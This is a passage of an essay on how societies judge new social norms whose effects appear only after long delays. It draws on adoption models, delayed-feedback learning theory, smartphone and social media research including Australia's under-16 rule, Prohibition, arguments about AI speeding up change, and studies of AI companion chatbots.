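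Mill also had to explain why some people who have known the higher pleasures choose lower ones. He replied that they have lost the capacity for nobler feelings, "a very tender plant" that hard conditions easily kill. This is sometimes true, but it gives defenders of any way of life an excuse to dismiss those who abandon it. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, finds a similar difficulty in *On Liberty*, where Mill relies on people having a tolerable amount of common sense and experience. People who disagree about whether a way of life is worth pursuing will probably also disagree about who lacks these qualities.

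The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned without having them, and also change what she cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman cannot know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her. Afterwards she may value her career less and her child more than anything, so she judges the choice by values she acquired through it. Paul concludes that people cannot make such decisions in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and choosing the one they would like best. Other parents can tell her how people like her usually feel, but they have been changed too. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

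The same difficulty affects a trial of a norm. An ambitious employee might oppose the six o'clock rule when her office adopts it, but be glad of it after twenty years of free evenings, when she cares more about her friends than about promotion. At fifty she calls this change growing up, though at thirty she would have called it a loss of ambition. She is competent by Mill's standard because she has known both ways of working, but that standard gives no reason to prefer her later values to her earlier ones. Her testimony still has some value because she can report facts she did not know at thirty, such as how it feels to have time for a sick friend. Values also change under the old rule, and twenty years of evening messages would have shaped hers too.

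Competent judges are also mortal. If everyone adopts a norm at about the same time, then only those who were already old enough to live by the old one can compare them:

age of the youngest competent judge = age at which people come to know the old norm + years since everyone left it

If people must have worked under the old rule until they were 25 to compare it with the new one, the youngest competent judges will be 60 when the 35-year results appear and 85 when the 60-year results do. For the custody norm in the timetable above, a father who separated at 35 just before the change would be 95 when the last results come in. By then, hardly anyone is left who can say from experience whether the old way was better. For norms about childhood, competent judges may never exist, because nobody can be brought up from birth under both the old norm and the new one.

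### Evidence that remains

One reply is to compare places that follow different norms. The studies of divorce laws did this across American states, and New Harmony allowed a comparison in a single place. American Heritage's *Utopia, Limited* describes two communities that lived in the town within a dozen years, first a religious one that owned its property in common and then Owen's. The earlier settlers had cleared the land and built the town, so Owen had the easier start. But they also shared a faith and a native language, German, while his followers did not, so the comparison is between different people as well as different norms.

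Such comparisons can still help show whether a community's habits come from its beliefs or its surroundings. The Shakers were celibate Christians who held their property in common and lived in villages from New England to Kentucky. Coşgel (2021) reports in *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* that their farms were as productive as nearby family farms, and that eastern and western Shakers farmed more like their neighbours than like each other. An observer who visited only one Shaker village might have thought that their faith explained habits that came from the local soil and markets. The comparison does not show whether the Shakers were happier than their neighbours, since each group would have judged by its own standards.

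Observers who disagree can help with this, provided each admits facts that count against his own side. Brown thought New Harmony had been a fraud, but he conceded that its members could speak and publish freely. Owen's partners had money in New Lanark and would have liked to believe in it, but they objected to the religious views he taught there, and he twice had to find new partners. The last group included Bentham, who had an interest in both the profits and the principles. No one in this history was impartial, but they had different biases, so the points on which they agreed deserve more trust than any one account.

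People who have left a community may be the most useful witnesses to it. In the odds form used earlier, suppose that someone who still lives there would praise it nine times in ten if it were good and eight times in ten if it were bad, because she has adjusted to it or fears her neighbours. Her praise moves even odds only to 9:8, or about 53 per cent. Someone who has left may be less likely to praise it, say four times in ten if it was good and once in ten if it was bad. Her praise moves even odds to 4:1, or 80 per cent. Her criticism is less informative, because people often leave for personal reasons and may resent a good community. Former members may also remember a bad one fondly because they were young there. It therefore helps to hear from people who moved in both directions, and to give most weight to those who think the life they left was better than the one they have.

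We can have witnesses like these only if there is somewhere else to live. Schliesser notes that Owen wanted the government to apply the principles of New Lanark to the whole nation. If it had done so in 1816, a worker who disliked the system would have had to emigrate to escape it.

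## When a norm spreads before its results are in

No British government adopted Owen's system, so people could go on comparing New Lanark with other places. But some norms spread to almost everyone in a country without government help. The third premise of the argument about time is that a population can adopt a norm before its main results appear. Smoking, for example, became normal among American men decades before most of the deaths it caused. How much harm follows depends on how many people live by the norm when its results first become clear.

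### Adoption against lag

A simple model helps here, though it is only an illustration and does not describe any real norm. Suppose 1 per cent of people follow a new norm at the start, so the odds that a given person follows it are 1 to 99. Suppose also that these odds double every d years. The share then grows slowly at first, because few people know anyone who follows the norm, and slowly again at the end, when few people remain to be won over. The norm's main results take L years to appear in the people who adopted it first. At that point:

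odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 2^(L/d)

share who follow the norm = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

The table uses a lag of 25 years, about the time it takes to learn how a norm that applies from birth affects young adults.

| Years for the odds to double (d) | Doublings in 25 years (L/d) | Odds after 25 years | Share who follow the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.7 ÷ 99 = 0.057 | 5% |
| 5 | 5 | 32 ÷ 99 = 0.32 | 24% |
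| 2 | 12.5 | 5,793 ÷ 99 = 58.5 | 98% |

The ratio L/d is the number of times the odds double before the first results come in. This ratio and the starting share determine how far the norm has spread by then. A norm with a lag of 50 years whose odds double every ten years reaches 24 per cent, and so does a norm with a lag of five years whose odds double every year. A fashion in hats can spread across a country in a season without much risk, because people find out within a week whether the hat is comfortable.

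A norm that starts with 1 per cent of the population reaches half after its odds, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters, double about 6.6 times. If the first results take 25 years to appear and the odds double in less than about 3.8 years, the norm will have a majority before those results are in. Halving the lag helps as much as making the odds take twice as long to double. Anything that speeds up the spread without shortening the lag, as artificial intelligence might, makes an early majority more likely.

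The model assumes that nobody is put off by early results and that the norm never stalls. Most new ways of living probably do stall, so the model describes only the ones that succeed. It also ignores laws, which can change everyone's behaviour in a single day.

The first verdict is also based on the first 1 per cent of people to adopt the norm, who may be unusual and who lived by it when hardly anyone else did. Some results depend on most people following a norm, and these take about 6.6d + L years from the start to appear. With a 25-year lag, that is 91 years if d is ten but 38 if d is two. Rapid adoption therefore has the advantage that people learn sooner what life is like when the norm is common, although most of them are already living by it by then.

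### Missing comparisons and overlapping norms

When 98 per cent of people follow a norm, researchers have almost nobody to compare them with. In a survey of 1,000 people, they can compare 500 with 500 when half follow the norm, but only 980 with 20 when 98 per cent do. They would then need to survey nearly thirteen times as many people to measure a difference equally precisely. A larger survey would not solve the main problem, which is that the 2 per cent who don't follow the norm probably differ from everyone else in religion, income or temperament.

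Several norms can also be waiting for a verdict at once. Suppose a society adopts a new norm about childhood every five years, and each has a lag of 25 years. By the time the first norm's results appear, four more have followed it. A woman born when the first norm began has lived under all five, and what observers can measure in her generation is:

observed change = effect of 25 years of norm 1 + 20 years of norm 2 + 15 years of norm 3 + 10 years of norm 4 + 5 years of norm 5

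This gives one measurement for five unknown effects, even if the norms do not affect one another. Owen's eight reforms raised the same difficulty, but he could have introduced them one at a time. Doing that with these five norms would take 125 years. Regions that adopt the norms in different years can help separate the effects, as American states did with divorce, but only if they do not all copy one another quickly.

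### What delay costs a learner

Computer scientists study a simpler version of this problem. A company that advertises on web pages has to choose an advertisement for the next visitor before it knows whether the last visitor clicked. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) examines how much such delays increase regret, which is what the learner would have gained by choosing the best single option every time, minus what it actually gained.

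The effect of delayed results depends on the world the learner faces. In a stochastic world, the results of each option follow fixed probabilities, so a late result is as informative as a fresh one, and delay hurts the learner only through the choices it makes while waiting. In an adversarial world, an option that did well yesterday may not do well today. One method for this case uses several learners in turn, enough that each has seen the result of its last choice before it chooses again. Each therefore learns from only a fraction of the experience.

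*Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the order of the two bounds. For n choices and a delay of τ choices, and leaving out constants:

stochastic world: regret grows like √n + τ

adversarial world: regret grows like √(τ × n)

With no delay, regret after n choices would be √n in both worlds, or about 100 after 10,000 choices and 1,000 after a million. With a delay of 25, regret after 10,000 choices is about 125 in the stochastic world and 500 in the adversarial one. After a million choices, it is about 1,025 and 5,000. However many choices the learner makes, the delay adds 25 to regret in the stochastic world and multiplies it by five in the adversarial one.

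These are upper limits on what a good method will lose. Joulani and colleagues proved that no method can do better, but only for learners who also see what the other options would have yielded, which a society never does. *Adversarial Bandits with Multi-User Delayed Feedback* (2023) cites a later bound for learners who see only the results of their own choices, in which the delay is added to the number of options inside the square root. Under that bound, delay matters less when there are many options, because the learner would have been slow even without it.

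Some norms are close to the stochastic case. A baby's need for comfort at night has probably changed little since the first kibbutz, so what psychologists learned in 1994 about children's houses should still hold in 2050. Norms about children's use of technology are closer to the adversarial case. Companies keep redesigning the products, so careful research on the apps of 2012 may be of little use to parents in 2037.

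Even in a stable world, the loss from delay is limited but may not be small. It grows with how much worse the bad option is, and a society makes far fewer choices than an advertising company. After only 100 choices, a delay of 25 raises the stochastic figure from 10 to 35. If each choice affects how a generation of children grows up, nobody can wait long enough for the extra loss to become negligible.

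### The value of being able to go back

A bad choice does less harm if people can reverse it when the results arrive. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the value of this reversibility for wild land that someone wants to develop. Development cannot be undone, so leaving a valley wild for now keeps both options open.

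Suppose building on the valley yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. Leaving it wild yields 6 in the first period and either 0 or 24 in the second, with equal probability. Nobody will know which until the first period is over.

build now: 10 + 10 = 20

keep it wild for both periods: 6 + (½ × 0 + ½ × 24) = 18

keep it wild, then decide: 6 + (½ × 10 + ½ × 24) = 23

Building is worth 20 on average. Preserving the land is worth 18 if the planner ignores what she will learn by waiting and 23 if she takes it into account, so she builds in the first case and waits in the second. Her choice to wait doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since every figure is a plain average. Economists call the gain from learning the quasi-option value. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines it as the value of learning given that the land is preserved,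 which here is 23 − 18 = 5. The net advantage of preserving the land is 23 − 20 = 3.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that this value exists only when a decision is uncertain and irreversible and there is a chance to learn more. The planner learns about the valley by leaving it alone, but people learn nothing about a norm if everyone waits to adopt it. For norms, the argument therefore supports letting some people go ahead while others hold back.

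Waiting also causes a loss, which the first-period figure represents. If the wild valley yielded 2 instead of 6, keeping it and then deciding would be worth 19, and the planner should build at once. Condorcet's plan for gradual abolition ignored this kind of loss because the people who would have suffered it were enslaved.

Whether a norm can be reversed also depends on who is choosing. A country can change its rules about childhood every ten years, but people who grew up under the old rules cannot repeat their childhoods.

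### Smartphones and social media in childhood

In Pew Research Center surveys, 23 per cent of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a smartphone in 2011, and 37 per cent did in 2012. Among those aged 13 to 17, 73 per cent had or could use one by early 2015, and 95 per cent by 2018. The questions and age groups changed a little between surveys, but the figures fit the model above surprisingly well. The odds rose from about 0.3 to 19, or six doublings in seven years, so d was about 14 months. At that speed, a norm spreads from 1 per cent to half of a population in less than eight years.

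A girl who had a smartphone at twelve in 2011 was nineteen by the time nearly every American teenager had one. She turned 27 in 2026, so researchers can only now study how people like her fare in work and marriage. Researchers could study these girls' moods at fourteen much sooner, and most of the research has been about outcomes like that.

The best-known early finding came in 2019, a year after Pew's figure reached 95 per cent. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. According to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media*, digital technology explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. But the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) and in a chapter of the 2026 *World Happiness Report* that social media is harming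 young people on a large scale.

Platformer suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. One is whether social media has a measurable effect on the average teenager, and the other is whether it is safe for teenagers. A small average effect can hide serious harm to some. Suppose half of all children are heavy users and heavy use explains 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Heavy users would then score lower on average than other children by about an eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread. That gap could arise because every heavy user is slightly worse off. It could also arise because one in eight has dropped by a full standard deviation, enough to move a child from the middle of a group of a hundred to about sixteenth from the bottom, while the other seven are unharmed.

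It is also hard to tell whether social media causes poor mental health. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that even reviews of earlier reviews have found only small associations between the two. Unhappy children may use social media more, which would make it look more harmful than it is. Experiments could settle this, but an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* points out that there have been few trials in which people gave up social media, and that these were short and studied university students.

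Even a good trial of that sort would test one person's abstinence rather than a norm. A fourteen-year-old who gives up Snapchat by herself loses the group chat where her friends make plans. Researchers who look instead for children growing up without social media find very few. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026) describes a study for the Australian government which found that 96 per cent of children aged 10 to 15 used social media.

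Some of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. The United States Surgeon General's office concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether social media was sufficiently safe for children. People who think a new product should be allowed until someone shows that it does harm see little reason here to restrict social media, while those who think anything given to children should first be shown to be safe see a strong one. More studies of average well-being would not settle which standard to apply.

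### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia has tried to change the norm after it became almost universal. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The maximum fine for companies that failed to do so was initially A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch whatever is visible without an account.

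The law grew out of a plan by Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia. In CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, he acknowledges that children will find ways around it, but says they will use social media less than "if you didn't have a community standard in place". On this view, the law works partly by changing what families expect of one another.

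Companies acted quickly at first, restricting 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December alone, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. But many of these may have been spare or unused, because surveys of children found a much smaller change. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and of their parents, just before the rule and three months after it.

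| Measure | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who thought most others their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought those without it were missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed | 22.6% | 17.3% |
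| Parents who did not know their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children's well-being, sleep and self-esteem had not changed, and 65 per cent said the rule had made no difference to them. eSafety considers it too early to judge the policy, because platforms had not yet carried it out properly. Half of the children who still had accounts said one reason was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

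Children's estimates of others' use fell by more than their own use did, which could be how a norm starts to weaken. But eSafety warns that publicity and talk at school may have caused this change. The survey also had no comparison group. Children were a few months older the second time, and since use rises with age, the fall in use may understate the rule's effect.

Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and looked for a sudden difference in social media use between those just under 16, whom the rule covered, and those just over. They found no clear evidence of one, and more than 85 per cent of the younger group still used restricted platforms. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16.

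This is weak evidence that the rule has failed. The study was designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a more ordinary effect. Its method also suits rules that affect each person separately. A fifteen-year-old and a sixteen-year-old are often in the same class, and if fewer of their friends post, both may lose interest. A change in the shared norm would then lower use on both sides of the sixteenth birthday, and the comparison would miss it.

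The main results are years away. A child who was 10 when the rule began will live under it until turning 16 in 2031, and will be 30 in 2045. In the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026), the researchers say that effects on well-being take time to emerge, and they plan another survey in December 2026. eSafety will continue its surveys until late 2027. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a further study that will survey young adolescents four times.

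Meanwhile the rule keeps changing. In September 2026 a new law raised the maximum fine to A$99 million and gave the regulator more power to demand information, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*. In November Parliament made platforms responsible for their users' safety more generally. Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that this law takes effect in a year, which is about when eSafety will run its last planned survey. If children are happier by the end of 2027, it will be hard to tell which law helped.

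Other countries are not waiting for results either. Britain announced a similar rule in June 2026, and the French National Assembly has voted for one covering children under 15. Thorbecke, in *Banning kids from social media is only half a solution*, counts more than two dozen countries that are trying to imitate Australia. The norm of giving children smartphones spread before its results were in, and a norm against social media accounts may now do the same. If these countries act in different years, researchers can compare them. A group of experts quoted in BMJ Group's *Adolescent social media restrictions may reduce some harms while shifting others* wants evaluations to cover school, friendships and long-term effects, and argues that this need not delay action. Their position is reasonable if governments are prepared to drop a rule that turns out badly.

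### When people can still act on a late verdict

Norms are sometimes reversed after they have spread, as the history of alcohol in the United States shows. National Prohibition, which banned making and selling alcoholic drinks, took effect in January 1920 under the Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution. It was formally about as hard to reverse as an American rule can be, because only another amendment could undo it and the country had never repealed one. Yet the states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment in less than ten months, ending Prohibition in December 1933 after thirteen years and ten months.

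The results that turned people against Prohibition, including bootlegging, gang violence and police corruption, had appeared within a few years. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller whose family had given money to the campaign for Prohibition, announced in 1932 that he favoured repeal. He said that drinking had increased, that illegal bars had replaced the saloons and that respect for the law had declined. He was judging the policy by its supporters' own aims, but he was probably wrong about drinking, since historians estimate that Americans drank less under Prohibition than before. The Depression also contributed to repeal, because governments wanted the tax on alcohol.

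Going back was also easy. Anyone over about 35 in 1933 had been an adult when alcohol was legal and could compare the two periods. Many people had never stopped drinking, some brewers had survived by selling other products, and other countries had gone on selling alcohol. Even so, repeal did not restore the conditions of 1919. States wrote new licensing rules, Mississippi stayed dry until 1966, and drinking took decades to return to its old level.

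Results on smartphones in childhood will come under less favourable conditions, though a society could still use them. Each year there are new children who do not yet have a phone, so the norm could change for them without anyone having to give up a habit. Malinauskas had this in mind when he said he wanted to act early, "before the rot sets in". But children who stay off their phones need something else to do, and Thorbecke argues that they also need somewhere to go. If youth clubs have closed and other families no longer send their children out to play, one family cannot restore the old arrangement.

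The parents who could describe that arrangement are also getting older. Someone who has a child at 32 and is raising that ten-year-old in 2045 was twelve in 2015, when about three-quarters of American teenagers already had a smartphone or access to one.

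## Change at the speed of AI

Smartphones reached nearly every American teenager in about seven years without help from AI. If AI makes invention cheaper and quicker, more new ways of living may spread that fast, and some may spread faster. Whether they would then be harder to learn from depends on which parts of the learning process AI can shorten.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose researchers have to wait 25 years for a norm's main results and then spend five more working on the data. If AI made those last five years ten times as fast, the whole process would take:

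25 + 5 ÷ 10 = 25.5 years

The whole process is then only 1.18 times as fast as before, and even instant analysis would make it just 1.2 times as fast. Speeding up one part of a process can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

| Part of the process | What limits its speed now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a practice or product | Ideas, research, the work of building it | Possibly a great deal |
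| Offering it to people | Factories and shops, or for software almost nothing | Little, since software already reaches users on the day of release |
| Taking it up | Habits, money, what other people do | Disputed |
| Living with it | The length of a childhood or a life | Almost nothing |
| Working out what it did | Data, researchers, agreement on what counts as good | The analysis, but not the disagreement |

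If AI speeds up the invention of new practices but people adopt them no faster than before, they will have more to choose from and about as long as they have now to see how each one turns out. If adoption speeds up too, more people will be living by a norm before anyone knows its main results.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make the best-known case for a large speed-up in invention. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument starts from the amount of research effort in the world. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Companies, meanwhile, have been adding about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI each year, and more efficient models have been getting about ten times as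 much work from each unit of it. Together these trends would multiply AI research effort by about 25 a year. If AI effort ever equalled human effort and the trends held for one more year, then, with human effort counted as 1:

total effort when the two are equal: 1 + 1 = 2

total effort a year later: 1.05 + 25 = 26.05

Thirteen times the effort would produce less than thirteen times as many discoveries, because more effort can't speed up every part of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can reason or simulate, than in particle physics or drug development, where they need slow or expensive experiments. By the same reasoning, trials of norms about childhood should speed up least, because children take longer to grow up than most experiments take to run.

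To illustrate such a decade, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within a day would have led to a far riskier choice. If everything sped up equally, they point out, the same events would happen faster. The danger comes from what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people's thinking, conversations and learning do not. They compare it to a century of ordinary technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

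They conclude that learning by "trial and error on the timescale of human lifetimes will be too slow". They say this about institutions, but it applies at least as well to norms, some of which people can only test over a lifetime. The size of the problem is easy to calculate:

change during the lag, in years at the old rate = speed-up × lag

At ten times the old pace, a lag of 25 years spans 250 years of change, the length of time from 1776 to 2026. In the compressed history, California's divorce law of 1969 arrives in mid-1929. A child born that summer turns 25 in 1954, when researchers can first study her as an adult. By then, technology has reached the level we would expect in about 2220. The researchers would learn how easier divorce had affected children in a world that had largely disappeared.

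The 250-year figure holds only if the fast pace lasts all 25 years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for only about a decade of it. If progress then fell back to its old rate, the lag would span 10 × 10 + 15 = 115 years of change, still more than four times as much as now.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid change would bring distinctive difficulties, for which people should start preparing now. MacAskill and Moorhouse say explicitly that they are not arguing that fast progress is worse than slow progress, and they also expect great benefits, such as longer healthy lives. Their list of the last century's changes includes both the spread of universal human rights and the spread of fascism, and it would have been good for the first to happen sooner. People did not need a trial to know that slavery was wrong, so ending it faster would have been a clear gain. The arithmetic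 is a reason for concern only about norms that people have to judge by results that come late.

### From fast technology to fast norms

In the compressed history, social change speeds up as much as technology because MacAskill and Moorhouse ask us to imagine that it does. Their argument about research effort gives no independent reason to expect this. To get from one to the other, someone has to add a second premise:

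1. AI will make technology change ten times as fast.
2. Norms change at the same rate as technology.
3. So norms will change ten times as fast.

If norms sped up only twofold, a 25-year lag would cover 50 years' worth of change in norms rather than 250, however fast the technology moved. To judge whether premise 2 is plausible, we need an account of how technology changes what people think they ought to do.

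van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, take theirs from Dewey. They treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and to some extent share. A new technology changes these tools indirectly. It puts people in what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, one that feels wrong before anybody can say what the problem is. They try their existing values on it. If these do not settle the matter, they reinterpret them or work out new ones.

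In 2013 Google introduced Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and an internet connection. The company thought of privacy as the wearer's control over his own data, but people around him objected that they could not tell whether he was filming them. They came up with other ideas of privacy, but these mostly applied to Glass. The "right to be forgotten" applied more widely. People found that an old photograph or a conviction they had long since served could still lose them a job because it stayed online. In 2014 a court case against Google established that people in Europe could ask for such material to be removed from search results. Van de Poel and Kudina count about twenty years from the start of active internet use to that case. Sustainability took far longer. A German text on replenishing forests used the term in 1713, but it became a prominent value only after a United Nations commission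 reported on sustainable development in 1987.

In these cases people changed their values after running into the same problem many times and in many places. AI could speed this up somewhat by putting millions of people in the same unfamiliar situation at once. In a summary of the article, van de Poel (2022) gives the example of explainability, the demand that people be able to understand how an AI system reached its answer. It emerged as a value after machine learning had made many such answers opaque. But part of the twenty years was unavoidable, because people can't discover the harm of keeping an old photograph online until the photograph has aged and its owner has applied for a job.

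Some values do shift within months. Van de Poel and Kudina cite research finding that people gave more weight to health and safety relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this shift later partly reversed. This fits the same pattern, because the effects of the disease and the restrictions were visible almost at once.

Premise 2 therefore looks false for values. Norms, though, can spread without any such inquiry. Many parents bought their twelve-year-old a phone because the other twelve-year-olds had one, which required no new view about childhood. Fast technology could thus give people new practices as quickly as companies release products, while people still judged those practices by values they had formed earlier. Sometimes the old values would work well. In other cases people would feel for years that something was wrong before they could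 say what, and by then the practice would be ordinary.

### The pace at which people adopt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject premise 2 for a different reason. They think people and institutions change slowly whatever the technology does. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. A 2025 guide to their view, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, separates the steps between an invention and its effect on society. Somebody has to turn the invention into a useful product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations then have to rearrange themselves around it. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, list a speed limit for each step, and laws and norms are among the limits on the last one. On this view, existing norms mostly slow a technology down.

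They think the usual evidence of rapid adoption confuses access with use. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users in about two months but had only about 200 million a year later, and they attribute the early rush to curiosity. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. According to Narayanan's slides, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a 40-hour week, that averages 12 to 84 minutes across all workers.

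These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and people almost certainly use AI more now. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) cites estimates that over a billion people, or about one in eight, now use such tools. That count covers more than ChatGPT, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still applies, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as a user.

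*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, objects to their comparisons, arguing that AI has more in common with social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. It also argues that surveys of adults leave out the businesses that build AI into their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users.

The right comparison depends on the norm. A hospital that wants to let AI read its scans has to satisfy regulators, courts and its own doctors. Narayanan notes that AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, yet forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades. A lonely person who wants to talk to a chatbot on his phone faces few of these obstacles. The norms of private life, about friendship, courtship and bringing up children, face the fewest obstacles to change, and their main results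 also tend to come late. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is strongest for workplaces, where the results of new norms often come quickly anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a change in how people get access to new technology. In the 1990s most people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and had tried it at work or at a friend's house by the time they bought one. Now a company can give all its users a new ability on the same day, and each of them has to decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes adoption only slightly faster, although it feels much faster. Even so, the change matters a good deal for learning, because the old delay let cautious people watch the eager ones first.

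If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and a new norm takes twenty years to win over half the population, a norm whose effects take 25 years to appear would still have its majority five years before the first results. Such slow adoption makes AI less of a special threat, but it does not solve the problem. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw. That works for effects that people can see within a few years. They accept that their view is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

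The economist Robin Hanson thinks the trouble is much older than AI. In *AI is Acceleration*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that most worries about AI are really worries about the future, which AI may merely bring sooner. Until a few centuries ago, he says, cultures were varied, changed slowly and faced strong selection, so their customs mostly suited their circumstances. Capitalism then subjected businesses to fierce selection, but people used their new wealth to shield love, friendship, parenting and government from it. These parts of life now change quickly, with little variety or selection to weed out mistakes, and Hanson believes they have been drifting into customs that serve people badly. He expects the drift to end when competition, perhaps from cheap AI workers, forces culture to become adaptive again, probably under tighter control by large firms.

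Hanson is right that a society can change faster than it can gather evidence about the effects, even without AI, as happened with smartphones. The loss of variety he describes is also a loss of comparison groups, which makes a universal norm hard to study. But he doesn't measure the drift, and "adaptive" is a doubtful standard, because a custom can help a group survive and grow while making its members miserable. Similarly, a commune's long life is little evidence that its members lived well. One reader replied to the post that premodern cultures cannot have been so well adapted, since modern culture replaced them.

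Hanson adds that, if he is right, there is less point in thinking about AI in particular. But the pace matters even if the direction stays the same. A society that adopted a norm about childhood every five years would have five at once whose effects were not yet known. At ten times the pace, it would have fifty. Researchers could not separate fifty effects by comparing regions that adopted the norms in different years, because they would need an implausible number of regions. Going back would also be harder, because no earlier arrangement would have lasted long enough for many people to remember living under it.

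### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, affection or emotional support. Some people use products made for this, such as Replika and Character.AI, and others use a general chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the popularity of companions surprised most observers. People may be forming a norm that it is ordinary to tell a chatbot their troubles or to count one as a friend.

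*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, 2026) followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. According to Hedrih, in each of four surveys between 26 and 30 per cent said they had used a chatbot for social purposes in the past four months. These purposes included asking for advice about life decisions, so the share with anything like an artificial friend was probably smaller. The practice did not visibly spread during the year among these participants, whose average age was 40, and on average they did not use chatbots this way more often.

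The largest question about companions is whether they relieve loneliness or deepen it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which assigned 981 people to different ways of using a chatbot for four weeks. Some typed and others spoke, and some had personal conversations while others kept to impersonal subjects. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about eleven per person per day. The revised version of the paper reports that the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

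The second finding does not establish that heavy use does harm. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation at random, but participants chose how long to spend on it, and people who were already unhappy may have wanted to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one for four weeks was better or worse than not using one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) makes that comparison. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which is the size of a drop from the middle of a group of 100 to about 34th from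 the bottom. The researchers checked again four weeks later, and according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against the view that companions are inherently addictive.

Other trials suggest that the design of the companion matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes randomized trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user. The trials used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one trait. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment was strongest with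 moderately relationship-seeking versions.

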